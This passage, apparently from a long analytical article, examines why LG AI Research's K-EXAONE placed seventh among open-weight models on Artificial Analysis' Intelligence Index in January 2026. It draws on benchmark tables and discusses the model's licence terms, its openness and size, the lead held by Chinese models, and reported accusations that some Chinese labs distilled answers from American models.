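| τ²-Bench Telecom | 74.3 | 65.8 | 95.9 | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 22.7 | 23.5 | 31.8 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.1 | 18.5 | 25.1 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| SciCode | 35.6 | 38.9 | 45.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| AA-LCR | 55.7 | 50.7 | 64.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
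| GPQA Diamond | 78.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| IFBench | 64.7 | 69.0 | 67.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt together | incomplete | incomplete | incomplete | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| **Whole index** | **32.1** | **33.3** | **42.1** | **−1.2** | **−10.0** |

K-EXAONE scored ten points lower than GLM-4.7 and was behind on all seven tests with known scores. The phone-support simulation, the command-line tasks and Humanity's Last Exam accounted for almost five of those points.

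The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is much more even. K-EXAONE was clearly better at phone support and at reading long documents, but worse at following precise instructions and on Humanity's Last Exam. The differences on the seven known tests nearly cancel out, so most of the gap must come from the other three. CritPt can't explain it, since both models scored about 1 per cent.

That leaves office work and factual reliability. K-EXAONE also trails gpt-oss-120b in later ratings on the office-work test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* gives gpt-oss-120b 745, while K-EXAONE has 377. The ratings come from slightly different editions of the test, so the comparison is only a hint. But K-EXAONE may well have missed sixth place because it was worse at producing things like spreadsheets and slides.

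### Level on the older tests

In LG's own tests, Choi and colleagues compared K-EXAONE with several other models on more than two dozen benchmarks. One of those models was DeepSeek V3.2, which shared first place with GLM-4.7. The table shows the benchmarks most relevant to the index, all run in reasoning mode.

| Test | Place in version 4.0 | K-EXAONE | DeepSeek V3.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
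| AIME 2025 | dropped | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | dropped | 83.8 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | dropped (another edition) | 80.7 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | kept | 79.1 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| IFBench | kept | 67.3 | 62.5 | 69.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | kept | 13.6 | 25.1 | 14.9 |
| AA-LCR | kept | 53.5 | 65.0 | 50.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | kept | 73.5 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | related test | 29.0 | 46.4 | 18.7 |
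| SWE-bench Verified | none | 49.4 | 73.1 | 62.4 |

By LG's figures, K-EXAONE and DeepSeek V3.2 were practically level on the three kinds of test that Artificial Analysis dropped in version 4.0. The gap on AIME 2025 was 0.3 points, or about a tenth of one problem on a 30-problem exam. But K-EXAONE scored little more than half as much as DeepSeek on Humanity's Last Exam, and it was 17 points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 24 behind on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real bugs in published software. Version 4.0 therefore removed the kinds of test on which K-EXAONE could match a model ten points above it in the ranking.

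Artificial Analysis's own results support this less well. On its edition of LiveCodeBench, K-EXAONE scored 76.8 per cent, compared with 87.8 for gpt-oss-120b and 89.4 for GLM-4.7. Averaged over all three dropped tests, K-EXAONE trailed gpt-oss-120b by almost four points, so their removal can't be why it missed sixth place. About two thirds of its gap to GLM-4.7 came from seven tests that were already in the previous version of the index. The three dropped tests had made that gap look smaller, and removing them left tests on which K-EXAONE was already behind.

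Some of the differences in LG's table may come from the test conditions. LG used other developers' published scores where available and ran the remaining tests itself. On SWE-bench Verified, K-EXAONE used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple set of tools. OpenAI reported the 62.4 for gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek probably reported its own 73.1. K-EXAONE might have come closer to those scores with better tools.

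In LG's in-house test of everyday programming, K-EXAONE scored 71.9 per cent overall, up from 63.2 for EXAONE 4.0, but Choi and colleagues concede that it has a lot of room for improvement in maintaining existing code. Its command-line result also looks reliable. *GLM-4.7*, the page that accompanies that model, reports a score of 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Artificial Analysis found a similar gap between the two models on its harder selection of tasks.

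K-EXAONE beat gpt-oss-120b on 16 of the 26 tests in LG's table that both models took, but finished a point below it on the index. Several of those wins were on Korean tests or in competition mathematics, which the index doesn't include. For command-line work, LG reports K-EXAONE ten points ahead, while Artificial Analysis reports gpt-oss-120b slightly ahead on a different set of tasks.

### Knowledge and practice

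LG also tested the models without reasoning mode, which helps separate K-EXAONE's knowledge from its ability to reason. On AIME 2025, K-EXAONE scored 44.6 without reasoning and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 56.9, but that 12-point gap nearly disappeared with reasoning on. On Humanity's Last Exam, K-EXAONE scored 5.7 without reasoning and 13.6 with it, about half of DeepSeek's 10.5 and 25.1. Writing out the steps helps a lot in competition mathematics, which requires few facts. It helps less with an obscure question in biology or history if the model lacks the relevant fact.

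The comparison with EXAONE 4.0 supports the same conclusion. K-EXAONE has seven times as many parameters, but its scores on knowledge tests rose by only 2 points on MMLU-Pro, 3 on Humanity's Last Exam and almost 4 on GPQA Diamond. Its scores rose much more on IFBench (36.0 to 67.3), AA-LCR (14.0 to 53.5) and τ²-Bench Telecom (23.7 to 73.5). LG AI Research had clearly got much better at teaching a model to follow instructions and use tools. Extra parameters give a model room to store more facts, but those facts still have to appear often enough in its training data, and 11 trillion tokens may have been too few for 236 billion parameters.

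K-EXAONE's narrow attention window probably wasn't the main reason it trailed DeepSeek's model by 11.5 points on AA-LCR. With reasoning off, K-EXAONE led on the same test, 45.2 to 32.0, so it could evidently find the relevant information in a long text. DeepSeek's model gained far more from reasoning about the text.

Size explains part of the result too. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as K-EXAONE. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is almost exactly K-EXAONE's size, with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active. K-EXAONE did much better than Qwen on the agentic tests, scoring 29.0 to 13.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 73.5 to 45.6 on τ²-Bench Telecom, but Qwen scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, 18.2 to 13.6. These results support the abstract by Choi and colleagues, who claim only that K-EXAONE performs comparably to open-weight models of similar size.

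### Would an index in Korean have helped?

K-EXAONE did well in Korean, but so did DeepSeek V3.2. LG ran five tests, covering professional knowledge (KMMLU-Pro), difficult points of language (KoBALT), language and culture (CLIcK), mathematics (HRM8K) and long documents (Ko-LongBench, which LG made itself).

| Test | K-EXAONE | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro | 67.3 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 62.4 |
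| KoBALT | 61.8 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CLIcK | 83.9 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 74.6 |
| HRM8K | 90.9 | 90.6 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Ko-LongBench | 86.8 | 87.9 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| **Plain average** | **78.1** | **79.9** | **76.8** | **73.0** |

An index built from these tests would have put K-EXAONE five points above gpt-oss-120b, probably enough for sixth place. It would still have trailed DeepSeek V3.2, but by two points instead of ten. The gap may be smaller largely because none of the five tests involves the long agentic tasks on which K-EXAONE lost many points in English. LG didn't test GLM-4.7 or the models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi, so K-EXAONE might also have ranked above one or two of those.

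The most surprising result is on KMMLU-Pro, which tests Korean professional knowledge. K-EXAONE was meant to serve as Korea's own model, yet it scored about five points below a Chinese model and slightly below EXAONE 4.0, which scored 67.7. Korean was only one of the six languages that LG AI Research trained K-EXAONE to support, alongside English, Spanish, German, Japanese and Vietnamese. The low score also fits the broader pattern of K-EXAONE being weaker on knowledge than on reasoning.

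### LG's own explanation

LG AI Research attributes the result to limited time and computing power. Lee Jin-sik, head of its EXAONE Lab, told The Korea Times that the team had planned the model around realistic deadlines and infrastructure limits, and had used "only about half of our available training data". He called this first release a starting point.

The laboratory had already complained about its lack of chips in September 2025, when its co-chief researchers said in Asia Economy's *Hongrak Lee and Woohyung Lim, Co-Chief Researchers at LG AI Research Institute* that their infrastructure was "absolutely insufficient" compared with the state support in chips that Chinese companies received. LG seems to have had little spare capacity. Asia Economy reports that its chip use averaged 89.4 per cent, which presumably means the share of time the chips were working. More training would have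 required more chips or a later release.

The compute estimates make this explanation plausible. If the 11 trillion tokens were half of what LG had, training on all of them would have doubled the compute to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about the same as the estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. The extra training would probably have helped most with factual knowledge, and so with Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience.

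This explanation is weaker for the points lost on phone support and command-line work. Those skills depend heavily on the tasks a model is trained on after pre-training, and LG had only hundreds of simulated tool tasks. The unused half of the data may also have been less useful, since a team that has to choose normally uses its best material first. LG also had a reason to blame limited resources, because doing so suggested that its next model would do better with more.

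LG AI Research built its next model on a much larger scale. *K-EXAONE 2.0* lists 750 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, the same active count as DeepSeek V3.2.

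## Would another way of counting have changed the place?

Most changes to the rules would have moved K-EXAONE up one place or down a few, and one would have taken it off the list. Only a crude adjustment for size would have put it ahead of the leaders, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Rule | K-EXAONE's place in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best model from each company | 7th, as announced |
| Every model | probably 8th or lower |
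| Only models above 150 billion parameters | 6th |
| Points per billion total parameters | about 3rd of the top seven |
| Average on the 13 tests of the national model project | above gpt-oss-120b |
| Only models that anyone may sell access to | not on the list |

### Companies or models

LG AI Research described the January list as a ranking of models, but the list almost certainly included only each company's best model. Six different companies held the first six places, although some of them had a second open-weight model good enough to rank. For instance, MiniMax-M2 scored 61 on the previous version of the index in autumn 2025, a new high for open-weight models according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article on that model.

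The lower half of the list also suggests that it ranks companies rather than individual models. Two of the last three places went to American models. If every model were ranked, those two would have to beat all but one of the remaining Chinese models, including everything from Alibaba and the older releases from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. That's hard to believe, because OpenAI's best open-weight model scored only 33.

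LG reported in July 2025 that its EXAONE 4.0 ranked eleventh among models and that LG ranked eighth among companies. A slide by Kim (2025) of Korea's National Information Society Agency reproduces the scores behind those rankings. OpenAI held three of the top five places and Google had two models above LG's, so counting each company once leaves seven ahead of LG: xAI, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Anthropic.

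If the January list had included every model, K-EXAONE would probably have been eighth or lower. MiniMax released M2.1, an update to M2, in December 2025. If M2.1 was MiniMax's January entry, the original M2 may well have scored above K-EXAONE's 32 too. Two or three such models would have moved K-EXAONE down to ninth or tenth.

Artificial Analysis lists some models once for each setting in its own tables, as in *대형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(>150B)*, a Korean-language comparison of large open-weight models. *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* gives Moonshot's later Kimi K3 separate scores of 60 and 48 for its highest and lowest settings. Counting rows in such a table would give one model two places. Counting companies seems fairer for comparing laboratories, but someone choosing a model to download has no reason to ignore a company's second-best one.

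### Allowing for size

Artificial Analysis compares open-weight models within size classes. Its medium class runs from 40 to 150 billion total parameters, and its large class starts above that. K-EXAONE, with 236 billion, is large, and so are the five Chinese models that ranked above it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which ranked sixth overall, has 117 billion and is medium. K-EXAONE was therefore sixth among large models.

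Dividing each model's score by its number of parameters makes K-EXAONE look better. The table uses the likely January entries and, where an exact score is unknown, the range it must fall in.

| Model | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters | Points per 100 billion total | Points per billion active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 28.2 | 6.5 |
| MiniMax M2 series | 33 to 42 | about 230 billion | 10 billion | 14.3 to 18.3 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
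| K-EXAONE | 32 | 236 billion | 23 billion | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 33 to 42 | 309 billion | 15 billion | 10.7 to 13.6 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | about 355 billion | 32 billion | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33 to 42 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.3 to 4.2 | 1.0 to 1.3 |

Ranked by index score per parameter, K-EXAONE comes about third using total parameters and fourth using active ones. But this ratio is a poor way to rank models, because scores rise much more slowly than size and so the smallest models nearly always rank first. On version 4.1.1 of the index, K-EXAONE scored 22 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 21 billion parameters, scored 15, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs gpt-oss-20b*. Score per total parameter would rate gpt-oss-20b nearly eight times as high as K-EXAONE, though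 few people who could run both would choose it on that basis.

It's more useful to ask whether any smaller model scored higher. K-EXAONE does badly by that measure, because gpt-oss-120b scored one point more with half the total parameters and less than a quarter of the active ones. The lead is within the margin of error, but even a tie would favour the smaller model. MiniMax's entry probably also beat K-EXAONE, with almost the same total parameters and fewer than half the active ones.

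OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also needed less computation and memory than K-EXAONE. Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100 chip (quoted in Willison, 2025). K-EXAONE needs at least three chips with that much memory. LG AI Research promoted K-EXAONE as efficient, and it was more efficient than DeepSeek V3.2 but less efficient than gpt-oss-120b, which ranked one place above it.

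### The 13 tests of the national model project

The government's contest used a different set of 13 tests in its first round, and the results reverse sixth and seventh place. K-EXAONE averaged 72.0, while gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B averaged 69.5 each.

Asia Business Daily describes the 13 tests as the project's main evaluation criteria, and Digital Today as common benchmarks, but neither article names them. The much longer set of results in LG's technical report, by Choi and colleagues, still gives a good idea of why the order changed. The next table takes 13 tests from it as a stand-in for the official set:

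- **Korean:** KMMLU-Pro, KoBALT, CLIcK and HRM8K
- **Tool use:** τ²-Bench, with its retail, airline and telecom parts combined
- **Other:** MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6, IFBench, IFEval and AA-LCR

| Group | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (4 tests) | 76.0 | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| Tool use (1 test) | 73.2 | 63.9 | 58.6 | 79.0 |
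| Other (8 tests) | 70.1 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| **All 13** | **72.1** | **69.7** | **70.5** | **75.1** |

The averages are within about a point of the official ones. K-EXAONE leads gpt-oss-120b by 2.4 points overall, with 1.6 of those points coming from the four Korean tests and 0.7 from tool use. The two models are almost exactly level on the eight other tests. The Intelligence Index has no Korean tests, so if the official set also had a sizeable Korean part, that difference probably explains most of the reversal.

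The lead depends a good deal on which tests are chosen. Replacing AIME 2025 and IFEval with two harder coding tests from the same report, SWE-bench Verified and the medium level of LiveCodeBench Pro, would shrink it from 2.4 points to 0.6. But DeepSeek V3.2 is three points ahead of K-EXAONE on the stand-in set and leads in all three groups. Different tests could easily have made K-EXAONE sixth, but these results are weak evidence that it belonged among the leaders.

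A model's average also means little without the list of tests behind it. LG AI Research used 24 tests when it presented K-EXAONE 2.0 in July 2026. On those, the original K-EXAONE averaged 63.3 and the new model 70.1, according to The Korea Times (2026). The original model's average in January was almost nine points higher.

Ranking the models by safety, which the Intelligence Index doesn't measure, would have given yet another order. LG's own test, KGC-Safety, covers Korean social norms as well as general ethical standards. K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on it in the technical report, ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 92.5, DeepSeek V3.2 at 73.0 and Qwen3-235B at 66.2. But on WildJailbreak, an outside test of how well models withstand harmful prompts, gpt-oss-120b led with 98.2 and K-EXAONE followed with 89.9. K-EXAONE unsurprisingly did best on the test LG designed, but it also beat both Chinese models on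 WildJailbreak.

### What the licence allowed

K-EXAONE's first licence permitted commercial use, so a company could use the model to summarise its own contracts without asking LG. But clause 2.2 required a separate agreement with LG before anyone could make the model, or a modified version of it, available to third parties commercially. Without that agreement, a cloud company couldn't sell access to K-EXAONE, and a start-up couldn't sell a product that gave customers access to its own adapted version.

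Anyone who passed on a modified version also had to give it a name beginning with "K-EXAONE". LG calls the licence irrevocable but can end it without notice if a user breaks any term, and the user must then destroy every copy. That is an awkward risk for a company that builds its business on the model.

The models above K-EXAONE came with far fewer conditions. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek and Xiaomi used the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, and MiniMax used MIT or a variant of it. Artificial Analysis found no meaningful limitations in the licences of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.6, the predecessor of GLM-4.7. It classed Moonshot's Kimi K2 as requiring attribution, which means some users must credit the developer. None of the six companies reserved the sole right to sell access to its models.

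A ranking limited to models that anyone may host and sell would therefore have left K-EXAONE out. This matters because most users of such a large model depend on a hosting company. *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* lists about ten hosts for Moonshot's model and none for LG's. K-EXAONE was already old by the time of that comparison, so the licence may not be the only reason it had no listed hosts.

The licence was still looser than the one for EXAONE 4.0, LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, which barred all commercial use. European Open Source AI Index's *EXAONE* (2026), an entry on a minor update of EXAONE 4.0, found no training data or training code either. LG AI Research dropped the restrictions only with K-EXAONE 2.0. Artificial Analysis still lists the original K-EXAONE under its first licence.

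The Openness Index, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a month before K-EXAONE came out, measures openness more broadly. It awards up to 6 points for access to the weights and their licence, and up to 12 for disclosing the training data and methods. The score is then:

**Openness Index = points ÷ 18 × 100**

In December 2026 the public leaderboard showed only the top 15 models, and K-EXAONE was not one of them. According to Artificial Analysis, the first fourteen, including the American Olmo 3 models, each scored 89, and the fifteenth scored 83. All fifteen came with a substantial share of their training data, but LG has not released such data for K-EXAONE.

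The scale in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* can be used to roughly estimate K-EXAONE's openness. Downloadable weights earn 3 points and the licence perhaps 1 or 2. The technical report is fairly detailed on methods, which should earn 2 or 3, and its brief description of the data might add 1. The total is 6 to 9 points, or a score of 33 to 50. By the same reckoning, DeepSeek V3.2 gets 8 points, or 44, and gpt-oss-120b gets 6 or 7, or 33 to 39, because OpenAI disclosed little beyond the weights. K-EXAONE may well have been about as open as the models above it in this broader sense. LG was more restrictive about use, but it explained more of its method than OpenAI did.

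### Fourth in July 2025

EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, came fourth among open-weight models in July 2025. Six months later, K-EXAONE came seventh, although it had seven times as many parameters. The three models ahead of EXAONE 4.0 came from three different companies, so it was fourth whether we count models or companies, and the choice between the two doesn't explain the fall.

In reasoning mode, K-EXAONE outscored LG's earlier model, EXAONE 4.0, on 23 of the 24 tests for which LG's technical report gives both scores. The exception was KMMLU-Pro. But rank also depends on other models, and several competitors had improved faster.

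In July, LG was fourth, behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. By January, LG had overtaken Alibaba, but Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and OpenAI had overtaken LG, leaving six companies ahead of it. Moonshot and MiniMax had been behind LG on Kim's list, where Kimi K2 scored 58 and MiniMax M1 scored 63 against EXAONE 4.0's 64. OpenAI, a strong new competitor, released gpt-oss-120b less than a week after LG's July announcement.

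The July place was also less secure than it sounded, because Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Super, another open-weight model, had the same rounded score of 64, and MiniMax was only a point behind. The index then consisted of seven tests, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models*, and EXAONE 4.0 ranked seventh in coding and tenth in mathematics. It did much worse on some tests added to the index later, such as one on phone support.

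A change of tests could reorder even the top of the list. In July, Qwen3 scored 69 and DeepSeek R1 scored 68. By 6 August, they had 64 and 59 in the passage that Willison quotes, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. The gap between them had grown from one point to five. For the same reason, we can't measure LG's progress by comparing how far it was behind the leader in July and in January.

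EXAONE 4.0 was arguably more impressive for its size than K-EXAONE. By the size classes that Artificial Analysis now uses, it would have been the top small open-weight model on Kim's list, nine points ahead of Magistral Small from the French company Mistral. K-EXAONE was a better model, but it moved LG into the class with the strongest competition and stood out less there.

### Votes and other lists

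Models can rank quite differently by people's preferences than by test scores. LMArena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Aigazine reported LMArena's top ten open models in October 2025, before K-EXAONE came out, and no EXAONE model was among them. That list also had one model from each company. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 led with a rating of 1,422, and gpt-oss-120b was tenth with 1,354, behind a Google model with only 27 billion parameters.

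The ratings use the Elo scale, so the gap of 68 points translates into a share of votes:

**1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−68/400)) ≈ 0.60**

Voters would prefer the first model's answer to the tenth's only about 60 per cent of the time. Because the differences are that small, and because gpt-oss-120b ranks so much lower with voters than on the Intelligence Index, we can infer little from K-EXAONE's score of 32 about where voters would have put it.

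Epoch AI's list of notable models, which LG AI Research cited alongside the January ranking, doesn't help either, because it isn't ranked. The five LG models on it by then also don't all do the same job. One of them, EXAONE Path 2.0, analyses images of tissue samples.

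## Why did Chinese companies hold the first five places?

The strongest American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, kept the weights of their best models private, so a list of open-weight models could include only their weaker ones. But that doesn't explain how five Chinese companies got ahead of LG, which did publish its best model. Several of the five had trained their models on more text than LG had. Chinese laboratories also release new models quickly and borrow good ideas from one another, and some of them probably trained on the answers of American models too.

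### The five models

All five Chinese models are mixtures of experts, like K-EXAONE. For Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi, the table lists the models that were probably ranked. It also includes the two models that ranked below the five, for comparison.

| Model | Company | Released | Age on 11 January 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 22 December 2025 | 20 days | 358 billion | 32 billion | MIT |
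| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 41 days | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | 66 days | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | modified MIT |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 23 December 2025 | 19 days | about 230 billion | 10 billion | MIT or a variant |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 16 December 2025 | 26 days | 309 billion | 15 billion | MIT |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 159 days | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 |
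| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 31 December 2025 | 11 days | 236 billion | 23 billion | LG's own |

Zhipu designed GLM-4.7 mainly for coding agents, which work through a programming job in many steps. A reasoning model often discards its intermediate reasoning after each turn, so on a long job it has to redo some of it. GLM-4.7 can keep that reasoning and reuse it, a feature Zhipu calls Preserved Thinking. *GLM-4.7* reports 41.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 24.5 for the previous model, GLM-4.6. Zhipu recommends the feature for this test but doesn't say how much of the gain came from it.

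DeepSeek V3.2 saves computation with sparse attention, which uses only the most relevant parts of a long text. K-EXAONE's sliding window is less selective, because it leaves out earlier tokens however important they are.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to alternate between reasoning and using tools such as web search. The model reasons at length, generating 140 million tokens to complete an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, more than twice as many as an experimental edition of DeepSeek V3.2.

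MiniMax's M2 series uses about 4 per cent of its parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) notes that this makes the original M2 efficient to serve to many users, and that the model fits on four H100 chips. For M2.1, MiniMax concentrated on programming languages such as Rust, Java and Go, according to SiliconANGLE's *MiniMax releases M2.1 AI model for multi-language programming versatility* (2025).

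Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has much the same attention design as K-EXAONE. Xiaomi's *Introducing MiMo-V2-Flash* describes a sliding window of 128 tokens, the same length as K-EXAONE's, and five sliding-window layers for every layer with full attention, compared with three in K-EXAONE. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), published in March, gives MiMo-V2-Flash a score of 41 on the version of the index used in January. If it had the same score in January, it was one point behind the leaders and nine ahead of K-EXAONE. This is another reason to doubt that K-EXAONE's narrow window held it back much.

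### Where was Qwen?

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded Chinese family of models, but it was not in the top five. The previous summer, Qwen3-235B had been ahead of DeepSeek R1 in the scores Willison quoted.

By January that Qwen model was almost six months old, and the tests had changed. In LG's comparison, it was far behind DeepSeek V3.2 on command-line tasks. Alibaba had a larger model, Qwen3-Max, but did not release its weights. Alibaba's next big open-weight model, Qwen3.5, scored 45 in March on the same version of the index, three points more than the January leaders. So Alibaba seems to have been between model generations when LG AI Research drew up its list. Alibaba may have been the unnamed Chinese company in places eight to ten.

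Download counts also depend on the range of models a company offers. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, including small ones that run on an ordinary laptop, and developers often use these as a base for their own models. The ranking measures only how well a company's best model does on difficult tests.

### The Americans who stayed out

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, the year-end review for 2025, reports that American laboratories lead in closed models and Chinese ones lead in open-weight models. If the ranking included closed models and gave each company one entry, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would take the first three places, and Zhipu and DeepSeek would share fourth place at best.

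OpenAI could have published a much better model than gpt-oss-120b. Meta, once the main American publisher of large open-weight models, had released no new model since April 2025. These were decisions about what to publish, so the January list is weak evidence of which country could build the best model.

Chinese companies don't always publish the weights of their best models either. Publishing weights is a commercial choice for them, and they can reverse it. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro in March 2026 only through its own service. It scored 49, eight points more than the model whose weights Xiaomi had published. MiniMax did publish the weights of its M2.7, but under a licence that restricted commercial use, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026).

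### Five months is a long time

The models' age matters a great deal in explaining the ranking. Four of the five Chinese entries had come out in December, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about five months old when LG AI Research announced the ranking.

*State of AI* includes a chart that applies version 4.0 of the index, the version used in January, to older models. The leading open-weight model on the chart is first an update of DeepSeek R1, then gpt-oss-120b, then Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI therefore seems to have had the leading open-weight model by version 4.0's tests when it released gpt-oss-120b in August. The version in use in August placed gpt-oss-120b near the top but behind Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek R1, so its lead depends on the choice of tests.

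Zhipu's results suggest how quickly that changed. Zhipu reported that GLM-4.6, released at the end of September, scored 23.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard and 17.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 23.5 and 18.5 per cent. GLM-4.7, released less than three months after GLM-4.6, was well ahead of OpenAI's model on both tests. The comparison mixes two sources, but the gap on these tests seems to have opened almost entirely in the last quarter of the year.

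Frequent releases are also an advantage. MiniMax released M2.1 only 57 days after M2. With several Chinese companies working at that pace, some of them will have a new model at the time of almost any ranking. OpenAI had less reason to release open-weight models quickly because it earned its money from closed ones.

None of this excuses K-EXAONE, which was the newest of the seven models.

### Why give a good model away?

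Many foreign customers don't want to send their data to China, so a Chinese company that sells access only through its own servers has trouble winning them. If it publishes the weights, those customers can run the model in their own countries. The company also needs fewer chips, because other companies supply the computing power. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* makes this point about Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which could spread far beyond the company's own infrastructure.

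Publishing weights can build a company's reputation and attract outside developers, but users may pay nothing, and the next model still needs funding. Airbnb and DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer for the models they used.

The Chinese state helps fund the companies developing these models, according to the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives. Their November 2026 report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes open-weight releases as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They quote an instruction from China's State Council, the central government, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also write that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help to cover leading developers'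 heavy losses.

The chairmen want to restrict these models, so they have a reason to present every release as part of a plan. State support probably makes it easier to give away an expensive model. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing weights in 2023, and the commercial reasons might have been enough. Official policy doesn't entirely favor openness either. The chairmen themselves mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

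These motives explain why the models were on the list, but not why they scored well. Subsidised computing could also help raise scores, and LG's researchers had complained about that advantage.

### Learning from one another

When a laboratory publishes its weights and a technical paper, its rivals can adopt whatever works. Zhipu openly used DeepSeek's sparse attention in its next model, GLM-5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Zhipu didn't have to invent its own method, and DeepSeek had already shown that this one worked in a large model.

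Such borrowing could explain why so many Chinese companies reached a similar level at about the same time, but it doesn't easily explain why they beat LG, because LG AI Research could read the same papers. K-EXAONE uses the same main techniques as its Chinese competitors, including mixture of experts and multi-token prediction.

Published papers usually leave out a lot, though, such as how a team cleaned its data or which experiments failed. People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Zhipu, Moonshot and Xiaomi are all in Beijing, which *State of AI* describes as having the world's largest concentration of AI scientists. It seems plausible that this helps, but I know of no measurement of how much. <br>

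### Training on American answers

American companies and agencies point to distillation as a less flattering explanation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three of the five companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models.

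| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other technical data, and traced some of DeepSeek's to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

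In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also named Zhipu, Alibaba and StepFun in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. They wrote that MiniMax had used answers from Claude and Gemini to improve M2, and that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

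The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the charges groundless. It also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). With that argument, the ministry defended the practice more than it denied that it had happened. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's charges when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

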